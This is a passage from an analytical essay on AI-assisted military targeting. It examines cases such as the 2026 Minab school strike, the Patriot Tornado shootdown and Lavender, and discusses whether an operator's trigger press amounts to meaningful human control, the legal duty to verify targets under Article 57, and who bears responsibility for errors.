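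O'Connor, writing in November, lists "an over-reliance on AI" among the causes that media reports have attributed to US officials, alongside old intelligence and ignored warnings. Over-reliance on AI is the least well supported of these. None of this reporting establishes that an algorithm picked out the school, scored it or recommended it. The better-supported account is that people had put a building on file and nobody updated the file after the building became a school. It is plausible, but not established, that software moved the old entry through the process more quickly, or that people assumed something in the system had checked it.

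If the CNN account is right, the software correctly warned people about the mistake they were making, and they dismissed the warning because checking it would have taken time. This is close to the reverse of automation bias. A Patriot crew had a minute to decide because a missile might have been about to hit them, whereas the building at Minab had stood in the same place for years. The planners were hurrying because they wanted to strike a great many targets on the first day.

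The trigger press at Minab was probably the least informed act in the sequence. The sailors who launch a Tomahawk work from mission data that others have prepared, and they are too far away to see what it will hit. Even if one of them had stopped to deliberate for half an hour, they would have had very little information to consider.

The Pentagon had still not released the findings of its investigation by late November. According to Egypt Independent, it gave the investigation to a general from outside Central Command, who submitted a first version of the report in April. Central Command has held the report since then. Cooper told lawmakers on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). An official quoted by KEYT attributed the later delay to failures that went back years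 and involved several layers of possible missteps.

### Britain's digital targeting web

Britain is building a system with similar aims. Its Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027, with more than £1 billion of funding, to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons. In the Ministry of Defence's example, a sensor on a ship or in space might identify a target that an F-35, a drone or a cyber operation then disables. Since 2022, British policy has also promised "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets.

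In *Autonomous military targeting*, written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) raises concerns about human control, civilian casualties and the ministry's failure to record civilian harm. The official documents confirm that Britain wants faster links between sensors and weapons, but they don't specify how long a person will have to consider a target or what that person will see. There is no British case to examine yet, and if the ministry doesn't record civilian harm, a future one may be hard to find.

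### Mistakes people make without such software

These failures do not show that people would have done better alone. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 people. O'Connor presents this as an error by overwhelmed people, long before modern AI. But the ship had the Aegis system, which recorded the airliner climbing while men in the control room reported that it was descending towards them. Trusting the system more might have saved the passengers.

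CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, used cases from Afghanistan and Iraq to argue against relying on a human at the trigger. Work cites a figure attributing about half of civilian casualties to misidentification, and the Afghan cases give examples. In one, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. In another, a sniper shot at a farmer in a ditch after a firefight. In a third, a helicopter crew attacked a convoy of women and children because it believed it was preventing an ambush. In Iraq, friendly fire caused 17 percent of US casualties during the main fighting in 2003.

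These figures are shares of casualties, so they don't measure how often a soldier's identification was wrong. They do show that a person at the trigger doesn't reliably catch mistakes. CNA lists the Patriot attack on the Navy jet as an example of fallible human judgement, while Sharkey uses the Patriot as an example of how automation affects people. Both readings have some merit, since the computer misclassified the aircraft and people had decided how much to trust it.

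CNA's remedy is to do more of the work before an operation. From 2009, the international force in Afghanistan studied the "pattern of life" in an area beforehand, meaning what civilians there normally did, so that soldiers had fewer judgements to make under fire. A soldier who already knows that girls cut grass in that field every morning is less likely to think they are carrying rifles. Civilian casualties fell, and the missions appeared no less effective. Software could help by sorting through weeks of video, and CNA recommends using AI to do so.

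*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) gives a first-hand account of such a mistake. In August 2009, Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they fired at the wrong place. Two Rangers were wounded, and one nearly lost his sight.

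Ramos found the evidence convincing because it all seemed to agree. He thinks software that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. But he opposes letting a machine make the decision in close ground combat, where it would have to judge whether a child by the road is playing, hiding or planting a bomb. His proposal is attractive because the software would lead people to question their conclusions instead of making them more certain. The alerts reported at Minab were meant to do something similar, but people overrode them.

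### What the secret records leave open

The public can compare these cases only roughly, because governments have released very different amounts of information about them.

| Case | Records that would help most | Public by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | What the crew saw, the time they had, the classification rules | Yes, in summary |
| Lavender, from 2023 | Time spent on each name; how many names officers refused, and why | No |
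| Barisha, 2019 | What the commander saw and heard; the second review | No |
| Minab, 2026 | The investigation report; the log of alerts and who dismissed them | No |

Refusals are the largest gap in the public record. When an officer rejects a proposed target after noticing a playground, there is no wreckage for journalists to find. The known cases are therefore mostly failures, and they don't establish what proportion of machine-proposed targets people wrongly approve, or whether that proportion is higher than for targets people find themselves. Armed forces could publish refusal rates without revealing any particular target, though a high rate might mean either careful officers or bad software.

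Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI. Larry Lewis, who founded CNA's centre for autonomy and AI, is more worried about what happens after the attack. He told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", because without that check a military can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. Zhang (2026), in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, reported in July that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one.

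## Whether the person who fires is in control and responsible

When a military reviews a strike, the easiest fact to establish is who pressed the trigger. That fact doesn't settle whether the weapon was autonomous, whether a person was in control, or whether the person who fired is responsible for the result, and each of these questions needs its own evidence. Autonomy depends on what the weapon does without help, and control depends on how closely the weapon's behaviour follows what a person understands and intends. Responsibility depends on who has to answer for the attack, which may depend on choices made months earlier.

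### Cases where the answers differ

Suppose a commander sends a Harpy over a stretch of desert. Staff have watched the area for a week, found no civilian radars and checked the weapon's library of radar signals against the enemy's equipment. The Harpy is autonomous because it selects the radar itself, but the commander still has a fair amount of control over what it will hit and is responsible for launching it. A commander who sends the same weapon over a port that nobody has studied has much less control, and deserves more blame if it hits the wrong thing. People are still responsible when they choose to give up control, as drivers are when they choose to get drunk and then crash.

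Suppose a drone operator must approve each vehicle that the software marks, but sees only one image of it and presses the button within two seconds. Under most definitions that require a weapon to both select and attack targets without human intervention, the drone is not an autonomous weapon, since it can't attack until the operator agrees. But the operator has very little control over which vehicles it destroys. Whether the operator is responsible for a mistake depends on why the decision was rushed. An operator who had two minutes and used two seconds bears much of the blame. If a commander set the pace and nobody supplied a second image, much of the blame belongs to the commander.

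A person can also have control without deserving blame. An operator might study a rocket launcher for half an hour, consult the intelligence staff and fire, with no way of knowing that a child was asleep in the cab. The operator did nothing wrong, but should still explain the decision to an investigator. "Responsible" can mean that someone had the job of checking, that someone deserves blame, that a court could convict them, or that a state owes compensation, and one of these can be true without the others.

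Some diplomats have tried to build control into the definition of autonomy. A UN draft of July 2024 extended its description of autonomous weapons to those needing "only nominal human input after activation", and Article 36 welcomed this as a guard against loopholes. Under that wording, whether a drone was autonomous would depend on how careful its operator was, and the two-second operator's drone would qualify. In the same comments, Article 36 argued that no weapon or practice lacking meaningful human control should be permitted, which would rule out nominal approval whether or not the drone counted as autonomous.

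### What makes control meaningful

*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report by Article 36 on British policy. Governments have never agreed on a definition. The review *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) describes the idea as mainly an academic construct that is not yet part of the law of war. Sharkey's five conditions are one demanding account of it.

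Roff and Moyes, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for the UN talks of April 2016, start from two premises. One is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The other is that a person who simply presses a "fire" button when a computer indicates a target, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", doesn't have control in any substantive sense. From these they derive four elements:

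- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent;
- accurate information for the user about the intended outcome, the technology and the setting;
- timely human action, with the possibility of timely intervention;
- accountability to a certain standard.

The two-second operator meets part of this standard, because a human acts in time to stop the attack. But the operator lacks information about the setting, and perhaps about the software too. Roff and Moyes don't set a minimum time. They write that "timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days, and that another system could intervene where people are too slow. But they want designers to build for "the practical user", not an ideal one in a laboratory, which counts against a screen that only works for an operator who is never tired or rushed.

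Horowitz and Scharre name three components of meaningful human control. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must have enough information to ensure that the attack is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context. The weapon must also be designed and tested, and the operators trained, so that they can control its use effectively.

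Horowitz and Scharre's main example is a pilot who fires at an aircraft too far away to see, perhaps with only seconds to decide. They consider this pilot to be in meaningful control, so the drone operator can't be said to lack control merely for deciding quickly or relying on a machine. But the pilot gets several separate facts about the aircraft from the machine, and any of them could be a reason to hold fire. If the drone operator has only a box labelled "launcher", nothing in it could change the operator's mind.

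The third component matters as much. A crew may reasonably act fast on the output of a system that others have tested in similar conditions. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had also been trained, but to react quickly and trust a system whose criteria were too broad. That would hardly be what Horowitz and Scharre mean by proper training.

The philosophical account in Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) starts instead, according to Liu and Xu, from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action if it came from a process in them that responds to reasons and that they accept as their own. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven apply this theory to people and machines together and arrive at two conditions.

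They call one condition *tracking*. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. For the drone, the system includes the operator as well as the software. Suppose an ambulance stops beside a marked launcher. The people who sent the drone would count that as a reason to wait. If the software only matches shapes and the operator approves every match, the missile launches anyway, and the system fails to track their reasons. A careful operator would stop the launch. Better software might too, so a weapon could satisfy this condition without anyone pressing the button.

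The other condition, *tracing*, requires that the outcome can always be traced back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation who is in a position to understand what the system can do and their own moral role in it. The two-second operator probably isn't that person. The necessary knowledge may also be split between an engineer who understands the classifier and a commander who knows the valley. Even if someone does qualify, it need not be the person who fired.

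DiNapoli proposes a simpler test, under which control is generally meaningful if a human can still understand and shape the system's outcomes. The operator doesn't need to know the code, just as a mortar crew doesn't need to know Newtonian physics. DiNapoli also rejects the demand that a person review everything the machine reviewed, since nobody expects a conductor to play every instrument. That comparison holds only up to a point, because a conductor can hear the whole orchestra, while an operator who sees only the vehicles the software marked can't tell what it missed.

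On this account, people can exercise control as designers and testers, as operators, or as supervisors, and less control in one role requires more in another. DiNapoli doesn't count a "reflexive red-button-pusher" as a controlling operator. But if the testing was very thorough and a supervisor can halt the mission, the armed force might have meaningful control of the drone even though the person pressing the button has almost none. All these accounts treat pressing the button alone as insufficient, and their deepest disagreement is probably over whether the operator must have the missing control or other people can supply it.

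### The legal duty to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to check that its targets are military, are not civilians or civilian objects, and are not protected by any other rule in the treaty. The United States has not joined the treaty, but Sari notes that the duty is also recognised as customary law, which applies to states whether or not they have joined.

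When governments negotiated the article, Switzerland and Austria thought it could realistically apply only to senior commanders. Sari finds that most states now read it more broadly. Under the British military manual, the responsibility depends on whether a person has any discretion in how to carry out the attack, so it extends to individual soldiers who open fire on their own initiative.

If a government relies on the trigger press to claim that the operator selects the target by approving it, then it also has to accept that the operator decides upon an attack and has a duty to verify the target. It can't reasonably treat the operator as the decision-maker when classifying the weapon and as a mere executor when asked who checked the target. If the operator really has no discretion, then others select the target and have the duty to verify it.

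"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, given humanitarian and military considerations. The negotiators rejected a draft that would have required attackers to *ensure* they had identified a military objective, because no one can guarantee that. An attacker who checks properly and makes an honest mistake has therefore complied. An operator who could have checked but approved everything instead seems to have breached the duty, even if every vehicle turned out to be a launcher.

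States differ on how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. Sari reports that Norway requires this to be more likely than not, and that France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". The United States requires a good-faith belief based on more than "mere speculation", and its manual adds that being a male of military age is not enough by itself to make someone a target. In Gaza, the quick check that some officers described was mainly to confirm that the person was a man. If that account is right, the case for attacking rested almost wholly on the program's score and the intelligence behind it.

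Courts have looked for evidence about the particular target. At the trial of Pavle Strugar over the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik, the judges did not accept the claim that enemy forces might have been inside the walls, because they found no credible intelligence to support it. A target mark on a screen is better evidence than an unsupported claim, but how much better depends on what is known about the software's errors.

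### What people can have done before the press

Sari divides verification into four elements: gathering information, assessing its reliability, characterising the target in law, and fixing the particular target, which means confirming that the object about to be hit is the one assessed in the earlier steps. The table applies these elements to the Harpy, as Sari does, and to two drone operators.

| Element | Harpy | Operator with one image and two seconds | Operator with time and a second source |
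|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Staff study the enemy's radars; the weapon senses signals | Staff and software do it | The operator adds to it |
| Assessing reliability | People set the threshold; the weapon scores the match | People set the threshold; the software scores the match | The operator also compares the sources |
| Legal characterisation | People settle it for the class of radar | People settle it for the class of vehicle | The operator also considers this vehicle and its crew |
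| Fixing the particular target | The weapon does it | The software does it; the operator agrees | The operator can do it |

People can finish some of this work long before an attack, but they can't identify the particular target until there is one. On the drone, the operator presses the trigger after the software has found a vehicle and before the missile launches, so the operator is the only person in the chain who is present when this last element could be completed. This is the best legal reason for having an operator there, and it no longer holds if the operator can see only the software's conclusion.

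The operator's check also matters more on the drone than it would on a Harpy, because the drone's camera can identify a target only by its appearance. If the target is a moving vehicle, a person or machine must track it between the match and the strike.

Other duties also depend on the particular target. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. People can estimate that harm only for a specific launcher, because it depends on whether the launcher is parked in a field or beside a clinic. In two seconds the operator could perhaps notice the clinic, if the image is wide enough to include it.

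### Whether verification must be complete at activation

When a weapon finds its own target after launch, no person is present for the last element. The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) holds that humans must judge whether an attack is lawful, that they "remain accountable for these determinations", and that they cannot hand them to a machine process. Since an autonomous weapon acts without human intervention once it is active, people must make that judgement before activating it. Commanders must ensure that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful, throughout the area and time in which it is active, allowing for foreseeable changes.

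That is possible only if the number of potential outcomes is small. The ICRC therefore wants such weapons kept away from civilians, with strict limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of use. It would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, whose legal status can change just before a strike, for example when a soldier surrenders.

Sari objects that nobody can verify a particular target at activation, because the weapon has not found one yet, so the duty to verify must continue after launch. In Sari's view, anyone who insists that only humans may make legal assessments must either conclude that no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful, which neither the ICRC nor most states believe, or accept that a machine may carry out part of the verification.

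Sari chooses the second. Article 57 names the people who owe the duty but doesn't restrict the instruments they may use to fulfil it. For instance, a weapon that holds fire whenever its confidence falls below a set level can give effect to the rule that a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt. Whether that level is high enough is a question about the quality of the system. The people remain bound by the duty and answer for whether the machine they relied on could do the job.

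The ICRC's position is stronger against this objection when staff have verified that every radar in an area is hostile and nobody can bring in another before the Harpy's search ends, because they have then verified whichever radar it attacks. The objection has more force when new objects can arrive during the search, which is also when a searching weapon is most useful. Sari's alternative has a different drawback. The machine finishes the verification when the person who has the duty to verify may be unable to intervene, so that person's only real safeguard is the quality of earlier testing. Even Sari doubts that present systems can judge proportionality. The choices are to send the information back to a human, which takes time, or to program the weapon to break off whenever civilians may be at risk, which makes it much less useful.

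The ICRC paper doesn't cover decision-support systems, and its argument about timing concerns weapons that act without further human input, so it doesn't apply directly to an operator who approves each target. Sari's reading of "feasible" is more directly relevant, because it requires people's involvement, other things being equal, where they can verify a target themselves with more confidence than the machine, unless the delay would destroy the point of the attack. A state that already has an operator approving each target will find it hard to argue that ten more seconds of checking were impossible, unless the launcher was about to fire or drive away. A commander's wish to get through more targets in less time is a weaker reason for skipping the check.

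### Operators who take the blame

Suppose an operator with two seconds, one image and an order to keep up approves a strike on a vehicle that turns out to be a lorry full of farm workers. The record contains the operator's name beside the word "approved". The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this kind of position a "moral crumple zone", in a 2019 article with that title. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

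One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A valve had stuck open, but the operators thought it was closed because of a control room light, which showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts stressed operator error, although the operators had acted on what the panel showed. The drone operator could be in much the same position if the word "launcher" on the screen means only that a score passed a threshold.

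These are civilian accidents, so they don't show how often armed forces treat operators this way. The British inquiry into the Tornado is a partial counterexample, because it examined the classification criteria, the training and the missing communications equipment as well as the crew. But that took a formal investigation, and without one, the person who fired is the easiest to identify.

Operators can't use this argument to excuse everything. An operator who had the time and the means to look, but didn't bother, made a choice. One who knows that the approvals are empty is responsible for continuing to give them, much as a notary is responsible for witnessing signatures without watching anyone sign. This is a different fault from choosing the wrong target, and a smaller one if refusing would only have led a superior to assign someone else.

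### Answering for the whole arrangement

The usual reply to Elish's worry is that responsibility can extend beyond the operator. Roff and Moyes accept that the primary accountability may lie with the people whose actions most directly tie the system together, but they want the wider organisations that produce such systems to be accountable too. In DiNapoli's example, a commander orders a drone to attack a man aged thirty to forty in a blue hat within a small area, and the drone kills a civilian.

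- If several men there fitted the description, or the real target wore no hat, the commander and the intelligence staff are mainly responsible.
- If the drone mistook yellow for blue, the designers and testers may be.
- If the drone could never tell the two colours apart and nobody had told the commander, the fault may lie with whoever trained its operators.

The example is a good guide for an investigator, but it rests on a large assumption. DiNapoli supposes that the state had ensured meaningful human control and then finds that accountability follows, which leaves out the hard cases, where the state had not ensured that control.

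Critics of autonomous weapons warn of a responsibility gap, which Horowitz and Scharre call an "accountability gap". If a weapon malfunctions and attacks the wrong target, perhaps no one is responsible, because none of the people who designed, tested and launched it chose that target. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots told the UN talks in March, in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control. This is persuasive as a claim about fairness to operators but goes too far as a general claim, because a commander who sent a Harpy over a port without studying it first is responsible for acting without control.

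Criminal law still leaves a gap when a software error leads to an attack on civilians. Deliberately attacking civilians is a war crime, but an honest mistake usually isn't, whether the mistake was a soldier's or a program's. A commander can be guilty of failing to stop subordinates' crimes that the commander knew about or had reason to know about. That rule is hard to apply if the operator committed no crime and the error was in the software. Engineers are even harder to hold responsible, since they may have finished their work years before the war.

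Commanders still have duties under Article 57. Sari cites the committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, which concluded that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence and direct the forces to use the available technical means to identify targets properly. A commander who allows two seconds per target, knowing how often the software is wrong, could breach that duty without touching a trigger. Under Article 91 of the same treaty, a state that is party to a conflict is also responsible for everything its armed forces do and may have to pay compensation for violations, even if no particular operator is proven guilty.

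Under the June 2026 draft of the UN text, as quoted by Sari, states, parties to conflicts and individuals remain responsible at all times because "responsibility cannot be transferred to machines". The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS also called for a responsible chain of command in which a human assesses the legal obligations. Wording like this stops a government from blaming the computer, but it doesn't help determine which of the humans involved is responsible.

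That choice is difficult because each person can reasonably rely on another. In the case of the drone whose software was wrong about two flags in five, the engineers reported the error rate and expected operators to catch the mistakes. The commander assumed that the engineers wouldn't have released a bad product, and set a fast pace. The operators assumed that someone had checked the software, since the pace would make no sense otherwise. Nobody verified the lorry, though all of them might have acted in good faith.

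An armed force can prevent much of this by assigning the four elements before an operation: who vouches for the intelligence, who knows the software's error rate, who has decided that this class of object is lawful to attack, and who confirms the particular vehicle. If the operator has to confirm the vehicle, the force has to provide the time and the second source needed, and accept refusals. DiNapoli adds that any serious inquiry needs traceability and record-keeping. A record of the trigger press alone would lead investigators to the operator, so they would also need the image on the screen, how many seconds the operator had, the known error rate and the name of the officer who set the pace.
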